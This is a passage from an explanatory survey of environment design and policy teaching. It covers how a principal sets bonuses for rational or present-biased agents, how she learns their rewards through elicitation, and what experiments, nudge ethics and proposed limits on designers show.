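The principal can do better than this without knowing the bias exactly. Suppose she knows only that $k$ is between 0 and 2. Bonuses of 5/9 for moving on from room 1 and 4/3 for moving on from room 2 are just enough for $k = 2$ and more than enough for any smaller value. They total about 1.89, less than a third of what she would pay if she knew only ε. She can also protect herself against small errors by applying ε to the values the agent perceives. With $k = 1$ and a perceived loss of at most 0.1 at each choice, the total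 bonus rises from 0.58 to just over 0.73. These designs still fail if the agent is biased in some other way. For example, a myopic agent would turn down the 5/9 and leave room 1 with his 2.

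## How can the principal learn the agent's rewards and biases?

So far the principal has known something about the agent, such as his exact rewards, a range for his bias or a limit on his errors. Usually she has to learn this by watching him, but any one policy is consistent with many reward functions. The optimality inequalities that give the smallest bonuses also describe all of these reward functions. In the opposed rooms, an agent who walks to room 2 and leaves there might value the two exits and room 3 at 2, 3 and 1, or at 20, 30 and 10. He behaves the same way in both cases, but she needs a bonus of 2 to get him to room 3 in the first and 20 in the second.

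An engineer who wants a machine to imitate the agent can ignore this difference, because either set of rewards produces the right behaviour, but it matters to a principal who offers incentives. In their workshop paper, Zhang and Parkes mention a car buyer who won't be swayed by a five-dollar discount. A principal who had learned only the relative sizes of the buyer's rewards might still offer one.

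### Learning from refusals

Zhang and Parkes have the principal change the incentives and watch again, a method they call active indirect elicitation. It works like this:

1. Record what the agent does without bonuses, how much that is worth to the principal, and which rewards would explain it.
2. Guess one of these reward functions. It must be one for which some affordable bonuses would bring her at least a small amount $\kappa$ more than her best result so far.
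3. Offer those bonuses and observe the agent's new policy.
4. Keep only the rewards that make the new policy optimal once the bonuses are added.
5. If the new policy is her best result so far, save the bonuses that produced it.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when none of the remaining reward functions allows such an improvement.

Suppose that in the opposed rooms the principal knows what the exits are worth to the agent but not $R_{end}$, which is really 1. He leaves room 2 with 3, so $R_{end}$ is at most 3. She guesses 2 and offers 1.1 in room 3. He still leaves, so $R_{end}$ is at most 1.9. She then guesses 0.95 and offers 2.15, and he goes on to room 3. If she cares only about getting her 10 and not about how much reward she offers, she can stop here, even though $R_{end}$ could still be anything from 0.85 to 1.9.

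In larger problems, the principal may have to continue learning even after a correct prediction, because her guess about the agent's rewards and biases could still be wrong and other bonuses could work better.

The search always ends because wrong and correct predictions can each occur only a finite number of times. She chose the bonuses so that, if her guess was right, the predicted policy would beat every alternative by at least the margin $\sigma$. Slightly different rewards would have led to the same policy, so a wrong prediction rules them out along with the guess. They fill a cube around the guess, with one dimension per state and sides of length $\sigma(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and only a finite number of such cubes fit into the range of possible rewards. A correct prediction raises her best result by at least $\kappa$, which can also happen only a finite number of times. When the search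 ends, her payoff is at most $\kappa$ below the best she could have achieved with that margin if she had known his rewards.

This guarantee is almost useless by itself because there are so many cubes. With the walk-home values of $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, each cube's sides are about 0.004 long. If there are 16 squares and each reward can lie anywhere between −4 and 4, the range contains about $10^{52}$ cubes.

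The simulated searches were much shorter. Zhang and Parkes compared four rules for choosing the guess and the bonuses, averaging over 10 random instances per setting and stopping any search after 50 rounds. The best rule picks a guess far from the edges of the remaining set and calculates how much the principal could gain if that guess were right. It then picks the bonuses that would achieve this gain by the widest margin, so that a wrong prediction removes a large part of the set. It averaged fewer than 7 rounds for every problem size, up to 16 states. All four rules averaged fewer than 15 rounds on the larger problems, but the one that considered only the principal's possible gain did poorly on the smaller ones.

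The simulation covered only ten instances, and the child was ideal to learn from because he planned perfectly and the parents observed his whole policy, including what he would do on squares he never reached. Real parents would see only what he did on the squares along his route. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang and colleagues extend the version with a fixed target policy to partial observations. Real parents would also have to wait for the child to adjust to each new offer, since Zhang and Parkes assume only that he eventually settles on the best policy.

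Mistakes are a more serious problem. The method never withdraws an inequality, so a single mistake by the agent can permanently rule out his true rewards. If a soft-max agent with $\beta = 1$ chooses once in each of seven rounds between two actions whose values differ by 2, he has about a 59% chance of making at least one mistake. Zhang and Parkes mention a Bayesian approach as future work. Under such an approach, an unexpected choice would make some rewards less likely without ruling them out.

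The principal may also overspend while she is learning, because her cap limits only the payments she expects under the policy she predicts. Suppose the parents put a bonus on a square halfway home and expect the child to cross it once. If he likes the square more than they thought, he may stay there and collect the bonus at every step. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the discounted total would be 3.3 times what they planned for.

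### Faster searches

A principal with a fixed target policy can guarantee herself a much shorter search, as Zhang and Parkes show in the workshop paper. The rewards that are still possible then form a convex set, which means that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The principal guesses the set's centre of gravity. If the agent's response refutes this guess, a flat cut through the centre separates it from everything that remains possible. By a theorem of Grünbaum's from 1960, any such cut removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds is therefore at most

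$$|S| \log_b \frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 - 1/e} \approx 1.58, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For the 16 squares this gives about 263 rounds instead of $10^{52}$.

Finding the exact centre is intractable, but the average of a moderate number of random points from the set works almost as well with high probability. The computing time still grows with the sixth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by 64, and Zhang and Parkes doubt that the method is practical for large problems. They suggest instead a linear program that keeps the guess away from the edges of the set, much like the best rule above. They tested it in a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange a website's links in a particular way. The linear program needed about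 10 rounds on average for problems with up to 100 states.

This search stops as soon as the agent adopts the target policy, so the principal may pay too much. In the opposed rooms, a first offer of 4 in room 3 would succeed, and she would never learn that slightly more than 2 was enough. If a bonus is useful in only one place, she doesn't need to learn anything to reach her target, because she can offer her whole budget there and see whether it works. Learning helps when she has to divide the budget among many states.

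The 37% argument doesn't carry over to a principal who is open to any policy, because she has to keep every reward function that allows an improvement through some policy, and these need not form a convex set. Zhang and colleagues have her run a binary search on her own payoff instead. She first tries for a payoff halfway between the lowest and highest possible, then aims higher if she gets it and lower if she rules it out. When the agent's parameters come from a finite list, the number of rounds is at most the number of candidates plus the number of halvings. With 20 candidates, payoffs between 0 and 10 and $\kappa = 0.1$, that is at most 27 rounds.

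When the parameters can vary continuously, the paper gives a logarithmic bound only if the set of remaining parameters stays convex in every round. This condition holds in the paper's worked application, where the agent solves a linear program and the principal has a fixed target decision. The principal must also accept a slightly lower payoff: the best she could get from a design that still works if the agent's parameters shift a little.

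The principal can learn from other changes the same way she learns from bonuses. If she closes a path or alters where an action leads, she gets another set of inequalities from the agent's new policy, and his rewards are still the only unknowns in them.

### Rewards or bias?

All these methods assume that the principal knows how the agent turns rewards into decisions. If she doesn't, his behaviour is harder to interpret. In the aligned rooms, where the rewards are 2, 3 and 5, a present-biased agent with $k = 1$ takes the exit in room 1 at once. But so would a rational agent who gets 2 from that exit and less than 2 from anything further on. Suppose the exit in room 2 is worth 3/2 to the rational agent and the exit in room 3 is worth 5/3. These are the values the biased agent assigns to the later rewards while he is in room 1, so both agents need the same bonus of 1/3 to continue past it.

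The principal can tell them apart by offering bonuses at different delays. The table shows how large each bonus must be for the agent to set out from room 1.

| Where he collects the bonus | Present-biased, $k = 1$ | Rational |
|---|---|---|
| on moving on from room 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| in room 2, whatever he does there | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| in room 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Only the biased agent discounts the later bonuses. Dividing the first amount in his column by each of the three gives his discount function: 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The principal needs to know the bonus in room 3 as well as the one in room 2 to distinguish him from an agent with a constant discount factor of $\gamma = 1/2$. Both require twice as much for a delay of one step, but for two steps the present-biased agent requires three times as much and the other agent four times. If the principal already knows each amount to within 1, she can find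 each one to within 0.01 with seven offers, provided that the agent makes no mistakes and his preferences don't change between offers.

The principal can find out whether the agent is naive or sophisticated by removing an option, such as the exit in room 2. Suppose she offers 0.4 for moving on from room 1. The naive agent moves on whether or not she has locked the exit in room 2, because he expects to continue to room 3 anyway. The sophisticated agent moves on only if the exit is locked, because the lock raises his value of moving on from 1.9 to about 2.07, and he would get 2 by leaving instead.

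The agent accepts 0.4 paid at once but refuses 0.5 paid in room 2, and no rewards would lead a rational agent who doesn't discount to do both. If the principal never considers that he might be biased, her list of possible rewards becomes empty. Zhang and Parkes's algorithm stops when the list is empty, because that normally means she cannot improve on her best result. She would therefore mistake the failure of her model for proof that she had found the best design.

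### Can behaviour reveal both?

These tests assume that the agent has a discount function and adds bonuses to his other rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, ask what behaviour reveals without such assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which can be any rule that turns rewards into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. An agent who leaves room 1 may like leaving and be rational, hate leaving and always do what he likes least, or have no preferences and simply leave.

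Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't solve the problem, because odd explanations like these are about as simple as any others. They need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of someone's tastes and biases is probably more complicated. More observations don't help either. Even the agent's responses to every possible offer would form one large policy, and the same result would apply to it.

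The problem is smaller for a principal who cares only about her own goal, because she only needs to predict the agent's choices. Two explanations that predict the same response to every bonus lead her to the same design. The assumption that the agent likes to be paid also rules out some odd explanations, such as that he always does what he likes least, since a bonus in room 3 would then give him one more reason to avoid it. But an altruistic principal, who wants the agent to do well by his own standards, has to know which explanation is right. If the agent leaves room 1 with 2, he may have got what he wanted, or he may have made a mistake that left him 3 worse off.

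In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the agent's planner from data, which required an extra assumption. They tried two. The first is that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how the agent plans. The second is that the agent is close to optimal, so the observer can start with a rational planner and adjust it. They modeled the planner with a neural network and tested it on simulated agents with several kinds of bias. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of the added flexibility. The paper recommends combining data with what is already known about human biases.

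Yu and Ho's model suits such a middle course because it fixes the form of the bias and leaves only one number to estimate, $\tau$ or $k$. In their main results, they treat the agent's rewards and bias as known, and in their appendix they explore inverse reinforcement learning in a simulation. A principal cannot learn from a simulation whether the people she deals with have a bias of that form.

### Environments that reveal the agent

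When the principal offered bonuses at different delays, she changed the environment to learn about the agent. Researchers in goal recognition design work on the same kind of problem, looking for the fewest changes that force an agent to reveal his goal as early as possible. For example, removing the grid robot's first step upward forced it to turn towards one of the two top corners at once.

That solution relies on the robot always taking a shortest route. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) considers agents whose policy may contain up to $u$ suboptimal actions, in environments where actions can have random outcomes. It gives methods for measuring how ambiguous an environment is to an observer who sees everything and to one who sees only part of what happens.

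The robot example changes considerably if the robot may make even one mistake. Suppose the robot steps left, goes up one square, steps right and then goes up three more squares. Its only mistake was the step right if it is heading for the left corner, or the step left if it is heading for the right corner. After six steps, the observer still doesn't know which corner the robot is heading for. Six is also the worst case in the original grid if the robot may make one mistake, so removing the first step upward no longer improves the worst case, although it may still help if mistakes are rare.

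*Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) covers other kinds of imperfect behaviour. The researchers train a machine learning model to predict how long an agent could hide his goal in a given environment, based on a model of how he behaves. They use the gradient of this prediction to improve the environment step by step. In simulations with optimal agents, this method worked better and ran faster than earlier ones. It could also handle suboptimal agents and more flexible budgets. The designer still has to supply the model of the agent's behaviour.

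An observer can also pay the agent to reveal himself. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a teacher who designs an exam to separate students of different ability. Their principal has a list of possible types of agent, which can differ in their rewards, their discount factors or the way the environment responds to them. She sees the agent only through imperfect sensors, and chooses bonuses $x(s,a)$ to solve

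$$\min_{x \ge 0}\; H(\text{type} \mid \text{observations}) + \lambda \sum_{s,a} x(s,a).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the principal expects to be about the agent's type after watching him, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonuses. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be the present-biased or the rational one in the table above. Without bonuses, both types leave room 1 immediately, so she learns nothing and $H$ is 1 bit. With a bonus of 0.5 in room 3, only the rational agent sets out, and $H$ falls to zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the quantity she minimises falls from 1 to 0.05.

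Wei and colleagues assume that agents follow a form of soft-max choice, which makes their behaviour smooth enough to use the gradient methods described earlier. They tested the approach on a random 10 × 10 grid with five types of agent, where the principal could attach bonuses to actions on 20 squares. The bonuses she chose totalled about 5.3 and reduced her uncertainty about the agent's type from 2.05 bits to 0.87, compared with 2.32 bits if all five types are equally likely. They raised her rate of correct identification from 29%, little better than the 20% expected from random guessing, to only 57%. The test also always included the true type among those she considered, and a principal who leaves it out will grow more certain of a wrong type.

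The principal can use these even if they offer no prospect of improving what the agent does, unlike the bonuses in Zhang and Parkes's method. They make sense if she can use what she learns many times. If she will deal with the agent only briefly, she may prefer to learn from offers that also serve her goal.

### Agents who mislead the principal

An agent who knows that the principal is learning may try to mislead her. In the opposed rooms, he would earn 3 by leaving room 2 and 3.1, including a bonus of 2.1, by going on to room 3, so he loses only 0.1 by refusing. If ten refusals convince her that he needs a bonus of 6, he has lost 1 in total and earns 3.9 more on every later visit. The closer her bonuses are to the minimum he needs, the less he loses by refusing them.

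The elicitation methods of 2008 and 2009 assume that the agent ignores how his behaviour affects later offers. Zhang and Parkes leave strategic agents to future work, but they claim in a footnote to the workshop paper that a simple rule can still teach such an agent the target policy if he is patient enough and the policy is within the principal's budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this for a principal who cares only about whether the agent adopts her target, and an agent who prefers any of her offers to none. He may hold out for a better offer, but he doesn't want her to stop making offers, and the more patient he is, the more weight he gives to the offers he would lose. She therefore gets the behaviour she wants, though not necessarily with small incentives.

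Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, use the agent's impatience instead. They study a series of separate rounds rather than an MDP, and the agent has a new, randomly drawn private type in each round. The principal announces how she will respond to each type he might report, he reports one, truthfully or not, and then both act. She sees only his reports and her own rewards, and initially knows neither party's reward function. The agent knows everything, including her learning algorithm, and maximises his rewards over time with a discount factor $\gamma$.

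Her defence is to delay. She doesn't use anything she observes until at least $\ell$ rounds later, and in the meantime repeats an earlier rule or announces an uninformative one. A lie can then benefit the agent only after the delay, when he hardly values the benefit. If no reward exceeds $B$ in absolute value, he will never accept a loss in the current round of more than

$$\frac{2B\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}.$$

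This makes him ε-optimal in each round, and the principal can make ε as small as she likes by waiting longer.

She can then learn his rewards from his reports by a kind of binary search. Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, because multiplying them all by the same number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change what he reports. (The scale did matter in the car example, where the bonuses were in known units.) After that, she chooses rules that make telling the truth his best option, with a safety margin for errors in her estimates. Wu and colleagues compare her payoff with what she could get if she knew all the rewards and he considered only the current round. Over $T$ rounds, her total shortfall is of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

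The defence requires the principal to be much more patient than the agent. With $B = 1$, she has to wait 73 rounds to keep his possible sacrifice below 0.01 if $\gamma = 0.9$ per round, and 986 rounds if $\gamma = 0.99$. An online shop with thousands of sales a day could do this easily. Parents who observe one walk home per school day would have to wait almost 15 school weeks before responding to anything they saw, even if their child's $\gamma$ were only 0.9.

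## Do such designs work on people, and do people gain by them?

The guarantees and algorithms described so far apply to agents whose decisions follow some model. Real people may decide differently, and even a design that changes their behaviour as intended may benefit only the principal.

### Grid games with a restricted view

*Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* reports an experiment with 300 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker played six games on grids like the simulated ones, for 50 cents plus a bonus that depended on the rewards collected. To make the workers short-sighted, Yu and Ho showed them only the rewards on nearby squares. Workers could see one square away in two games, two squares away in another two, and three squares away in the last two. The algorithms treated them as short-sighted agents with $\tau$ =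 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

Yu and Ho randomly assigned workers to three groups. The first group played on unchanged grids. The second saw rewards that the gradient algorithm had modified, and the third sometimes saw a message offering a possible bonus for moving in a certain direction.

| | Unchanged | Modified rewards | Action nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's average gain, in points | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
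| Average cost, in points | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Gain minus cost | – | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| Moves the short-sighted model predicted | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves the standard model predicted | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

After costs, the two methods did almost equally well. The principal and the workers had the same rewards, so a principal who assumed the workers were rational would have left the grids unchanged and missed these gains. The workers also gained, because each extra point the principal earned under the original rewards was also a point for them.

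The short-sighted model did much better than random guessing among four directions, which would be right 25% of the time, but it still missed almost half the moves in the first two groups. The modified rewards probably worked anyway because a worker who strayed by one square could return on the next move. The same accuracy might not be enough where one wrong move ends the task, as with the exits in the three rooms.

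The standard model's poor predictions are less informative than they look, because the model describes an agent who knows every reward on the grid, and the workers could not. A rational person with a restricted view would explore, and Yu and Ho do not report how well a model of such a person would have predicted the moves. The workers were short-sighted because the screen showed them only part of the grid, so the experiment also provides little evidence about people who can see what lies ahead and still ignore it. The principal could have helped these workers for free by showing them the whole grid.

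Yu and Ho set the budget high enough to get the best decisions from an agent who follows the model. The principal therefore never had to choose where to spend it, which is the hard part of her problem. Because both parties had the same rewards, the experiment also does not show whether she could lead people to act against their own interests, as in the simulations with opposed rewards.

Another difficulty is that the nudges may have given workers information as well as money. To someone who can see only one square ahead, a bonus for moving left suggests something good is on the left. Yu and Ho think this added information may explain why nudged workers followed the predictions more often. A fourth group with the same messages but no money would have shown how much of the effect came from the information.

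People also respond to designs meant to reveal their goals. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024), which uses the learned predictor described in the previous section, reports studies in which redesigned environments made human participants' goals easier to recognise. The direct benefit of these designs goes to the observer.

### Incentives that do the planning

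Lieder's team later tested incentives based on the shaping formula in four experiments with people. Scientific American reported that the participants made better and faster decisions and procrastinated less. Unlike Yu and Ho, the team also compared its designs with simpler incentives.

In the first experiment, 186 people played the flight game described earlier. Everyone was scored by the original payoffs, but some players saw altered ones. Players who saw the original payoffs lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those who saw payoffs shaped with the true value function gained a median of 5. Shaping with the rough estimate based on distance helped less. The 50-point bonus for flights towards Smithsville, which makes a worse route look better, did not significantly improve scores.

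The second experiment tested how to present the incentives, with 316 players and payoffs in dollars.

| What players saw | Median result per round |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs only | −$0.73 |
| Incentives built into the payoffs | +$0.42 |
| Incentives as stars beside the payoffs | −$0.50 |
| Stars showing payoff and incentive combined | +$0.17 |

With separate stars, players had to add two numbers for each flight, and they did not do significantly better than players without help. The two kinds of stars are equivalent in an MDP, so a design can be correct in theory and fail because people won't do the arithmetic. The stars had no monetary value, and the instructions told players in the last group that they could earn the most by always choosing the flight with more stars. Those players may have treated the stars as advice, as Yu and Ho's workers may have treated the nudges.

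The other two experiments used a to-do list. In the third, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments and earned $20 if they finished them all. Two groups saw how much closer each assignment would bring them to the $20, in points or in virtual dollars. In these groups, 85% finished, compared with 56% of participants who saw no points or the same number of points for every assignment. The incentives mainly helped people start. They raised the share who completed the first assignment from 60% to 87%, and 95% of all those who completed one went on to complete all five.

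These groups were small. 24 of 26 people finished in the group with virtual dollars, 22 of 28 in the group with points, and 17 of 29 in the group with neither. A gap as large as the one between the points group and the group with neither would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The fourth experiment added a second project that took about as long as the first but paid only $1. The team's method gave the second project's tasks negative points. Only 11% of participants who saw these points worked on that project, compared with 33% of those who saw no points and 42% of those who saw points proportional to the length of each task. The share who finished the first project, which paid $20, was 35% without points and 42% with the method's optimal points, but this difference was not statistically significant.

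### Making information cheaper

Yu and Ho's action nudges are payments. Thaler and Sunstein, whose 2008 book *Nudge* made the word popular, wanted instead to change how choices are presented to people without restricting their options. For example, an employer can enrol workers in a savings plan by default and let them opt out.

*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) applies environment design to nudges of this kind by modelling thinking as an MDP. The states are a person's beliefs, and the actions are mental operations, such as working out what an option would be worth in certain circumstances. Each operation takes effort, and the person eventually stops thinking and chooses. A nudge makes some operations easier. This lets a principal model attention, which discount functions leave out.

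In an experiment by Callaway and colleagues, 150 Mechanical Turk workers chose among six options. Each option had three possible payoffs with known probabilities, but some of the payoffs were hidden, and revealing one usually took one to four clicks, each costing a point. Revealing everything would have cost 36 points on average, and the designer could lower the costs by a total of 6 points per problem. In half the problems, the researchers lowered three randomly chosen costs by 2 points each. In the other half, an algorithm placed the reductions where it predicted they would most improve the participants' results.

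| Average per problem | Random reductions | Optimised reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the chosen option | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Points spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

The participants chose better and spent less on information. However, the algorithm had access to the hidden payoffs, so it could make it cheap to see exactly the numbers that favoured the best option. A designer with that information could have told participants which option to choose. Callaway and colleagues also point out that the clicks showed a thought process that a designer would normally have to infer.

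The method requires the designer to state her goal as a formula. She can maximise the quality of the person's choice, that quality minus the effort of choosing, or the probability that he chooses one particular option. The experiment used the second goal. For the third, the algorithm would make it easy to see whatever makes her favoured option look good, whether or not that option is good for him.

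### Steering people towards an arbitrary choice

A competition has tested that last kind of goal. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced it in 2019 to find out whether models of choice are accurate enough to engineer behaviour. A participant makes 100 choices between two options. The designer must place exactly 25 rewards on each option and tries to attract as many choices as possible to one of them.

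*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, published in 2025, describes tests of competing algorithms on 3,521 people, each paired with one algorithm. Participants chose between two sides, trying to collect as many rewards as possible without knowing how many each side held. An algorithm called RaCaS rewarded choices of the target side in a regular sequence with growing gaps. When a participant chose the other side, RaCaS at first gave no reward and also suspended the sequence.

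Participants could lose rewards when the designer succeeded, because anyone who always chose the target side could collect at most 25 of the 50. The paper's title attributes RaCaS's influence to people's attraction to patterns, which none of the discount functions describes.

All these experiments lasted between a few minutes and ten days. A 2011 House of Lords inquiry found little evidence that interventions to change behaviour, including nudges, worked across whole populations, although some had worked in short controlled experiments.

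### Which preferences count?

Whether a person gains from a design depends on what counts as a gain. This is simple to define for a rational agent, who ranks outcomes the same way at every moment, but harder for a present-biased agent, whose ranking changes over time.

In the aligned rooms, the agent with $k = 1$ receives a reward of 2 for leaving from room 1, 3 for leaving from room 2 and 5 for reaching room 3. One step before he enters room 1, he values these outcomes at 1, 1 and 5/4, so he wants to reach room 3. Once he is in room 1, he values them at 2, 3/2 and 5/3, so he wants to leave. A principal who locks both exits therefore enforces the agent's earlier preference over his current one.

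Most of this literature gives priority to the earlier preference. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a person's outcomes by his preferences at an imagined time before any of the decisions, when he gives all later payoffs equal weight. *Gamification of Behavior Change* (2024) applies a similar standard by recommending points in proportion to how much an action raises or lowers the sum of a person's future happiness. One argument for this standard is that the immediate temptation affects only a person's present self, while his earlier selves agree with each other. Another is that people often say they want help. Callaway and colleagues cite a study in which 68% of participants in American 401(k) retirement plans thought they were saving too little.

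However, the later choice may reflect better information. A student who drops a course may be giving in to temptation, or he may have found out that the subject doesn't suit him. As the previous section explained, the principal may be unable to tell from his behaviour which is the case. Even someone who has learned nothing new may reasonably care more about the present, and it is not obvious why a designer should correct him.

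If the designer isn't sure which preferences count, bonuses are safer than locks, at least for a rational agent. Suppose the agent who leaves room 1 is in fact rational and values the three outcomes at 2, 3/2 and 5/3. Locking both exits leaves him 1/3 worse off, while a bonus of 1/3 for moving on from room 1 gets him to room 3 without loss.

Bonuses do not protect a biased agent in the same way. The short-sighted agent with $\tau = 1$ normally reaches room 3 in the aligned version and collects 5. If the principal offers him a bonus of 1.1 to leave from room 1 instead, he compares 3.1 with the 3 he can see in room 2, leaves, and ends up 1.9 worse off. A rational agent would have refused any bonus below 3, so the principal pays less because the agent is short-sighted. The agent loses even though the offer is honest and he is free to refuse it.

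### Autonomy

A design may be objectionable because of how it works, even if it leaves a person better off. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* identifies Bovens (2009) and Hausman and Welch (2010) as especially influential replies to Thaler and Sunstein. Hausman and Welch argue that people can keep all their options and still lose some control over how they evaluate them. Bovens observes that some nudges work best when people don't notice them.

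Thaler and Sunstein answer that some arrangement of the options is unavoidable. On a ballot, for example, somebody has to be listed first, and *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* notes that the order of candidates has a small effect on how a population votes. This doesn't justify every arrangement, though, since an election office can randomise the order instead of choosing the one it likes best.

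The experiments provide some evidence that a design of this kind can work even when people are told its purpose. Players in the first flight experiment did not know that anyone had altered the payoffs. In the second, the instructions said that the stars were there to make decisions less short-sighted, and the combined stars still helped. Yu and Ho's action nudges are different in theory, because their prices are right only if the agent doesn't expect them when he plans.

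Lieder's team also asked participants in the fourth experiment how free they felt and whether the website seemed to manipulate them. The group with optimal points gave the highest median rating for autonomy (6.2, compared with 5.1 without points) and the lowest for intrusion. But the analysis covered only 49 people, and neither difference was statistically significant. Such ratings are also weak evidence of actual autonomy, because people can't report an influence they don't notice.

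*Nudges for Thinkers* objects to the assumption that people are lazy and mostly unaware of why they act, and describes them as actively determining their own behaviour. If that is right, people may ask why the designer has made something easy to see. A customer who thinks a shop displays its most profitable products at eye level may look elsewhere. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such reasoning about the designer's goals.

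A designer could also leave the environment alone and try to improve the person's decision-making. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges, which target behaviour, from boosts, which target competence. The two also differ in how reversible their effects are. Reversibility matters for incentives that spare people from planning, because people who get used to such incentives may plan less, a concern Lieder's team raised. A preliminary follow-up suggested no such harm when people stayed in the same environment, but the team had not tested other environments.

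But the principal may have selfish reasons not to teach. If she teaches the short-sighted agent to look two steps ahead, she can no longer get him to leave room 1 for 1.1. A principal who expects to disagree with him later may therefore prefer to keep nudging him, even while teaching would benefit them both.

Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *The citizen choice architect*, propose that people nudge themselves. The person who changes the environment then also acts in it, so no outside party can pursue her own goals at his expense. But this requires a sophisticated agent, who knows that he needs help, rather than a naive one. Reijula and Hertwig also note that existing voluntary methods of self-control have had mixed results and relatively few people stick to them.

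### Limits on the designer

Yu and Ho end their paper by asking how to protect people when the principal's objectives differ from their own. They suggest regulations or other constraints on the changes the principal may make, but leave the details to future work.

The details are difficult. One might allow only changes that leave a rational agent's best policy as it was, which is what the shaping formula guarantees. Consider, though, a mildly present-biased agent with $k = 0.2$ in the aligned rooms, who would normally reach room 3 and collect 5. The principal charges him a deposit of 10 for moving on from room 1 and returns it as soon as he takes his next step. A rational agent who does not discount would ignore the deposit. To the biased agent, moving on is now worth

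$$-10 + \frac{10}{1.2} + \frac{5}{1.4} \approx 1.9,$$

so he leaves room 1 with 2. A company that would rather not pay refunds could discourage claims in a similar way, without paying anyone or changing what a patient customer should do.

A stricter rule would require the agent's total undiscounted reward to be at least what it would have been if the principal had changed nothing. This would forbid both the deposit and the bonus of 1.1. But to enforce it, a regulator would have to know the agent's rewards and predict his choices, which even the principal often cannot do.

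Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose giving the people affected a say in what the designer tries to achieve. In their framework, Social Environment Design, a principal sets the rules of an economy, such as its tax rates, and many agents respond. Before each round, the agents report their preferences, and a voting rule turns the reports into an objective for her. Suppose that one set of rules gives three people 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 6:

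| Objective | Unequal rules | Equal rules | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 21 | 18 | unequal |
| Geometric mean | 4.6 | 6 | equal |
| Lowest utility | 1 | 6 | equal |

The principal then chooses the rules that do best on the winning objective, among those within a fixed distance of an initial set. Unlike the budgets in earlier sections, this limit can restrict her power even if larger changes would require no resources. It would give a biased agent only limited protection, because small changes can do considerable harm, as the bonus of 1.1 did.

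The vote may not restrain the principal either, because the framework allows the voting rule to include her own preferences, and even to give her an entirely selfish objective, such as auction revenue. People may also misreport what they want, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues leave to future work whether a principal could make honest reporting approximately optimal.

A simulated game illustrates the framework. Players pick apples from trees that never recover if an area is stripped bare. The principal taxes the apples and redistributes them every 50 steps, and the players vote on whether she should aim for productivity or equality. The players are software agents trained to maximise their rewards. For people with present bias, the timing of the vote would matter. They may choose a tax that preserves the trees if they vote well before the rules take effect, but may choose to pick all the apples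 if they vote with ripe ones in front of them.
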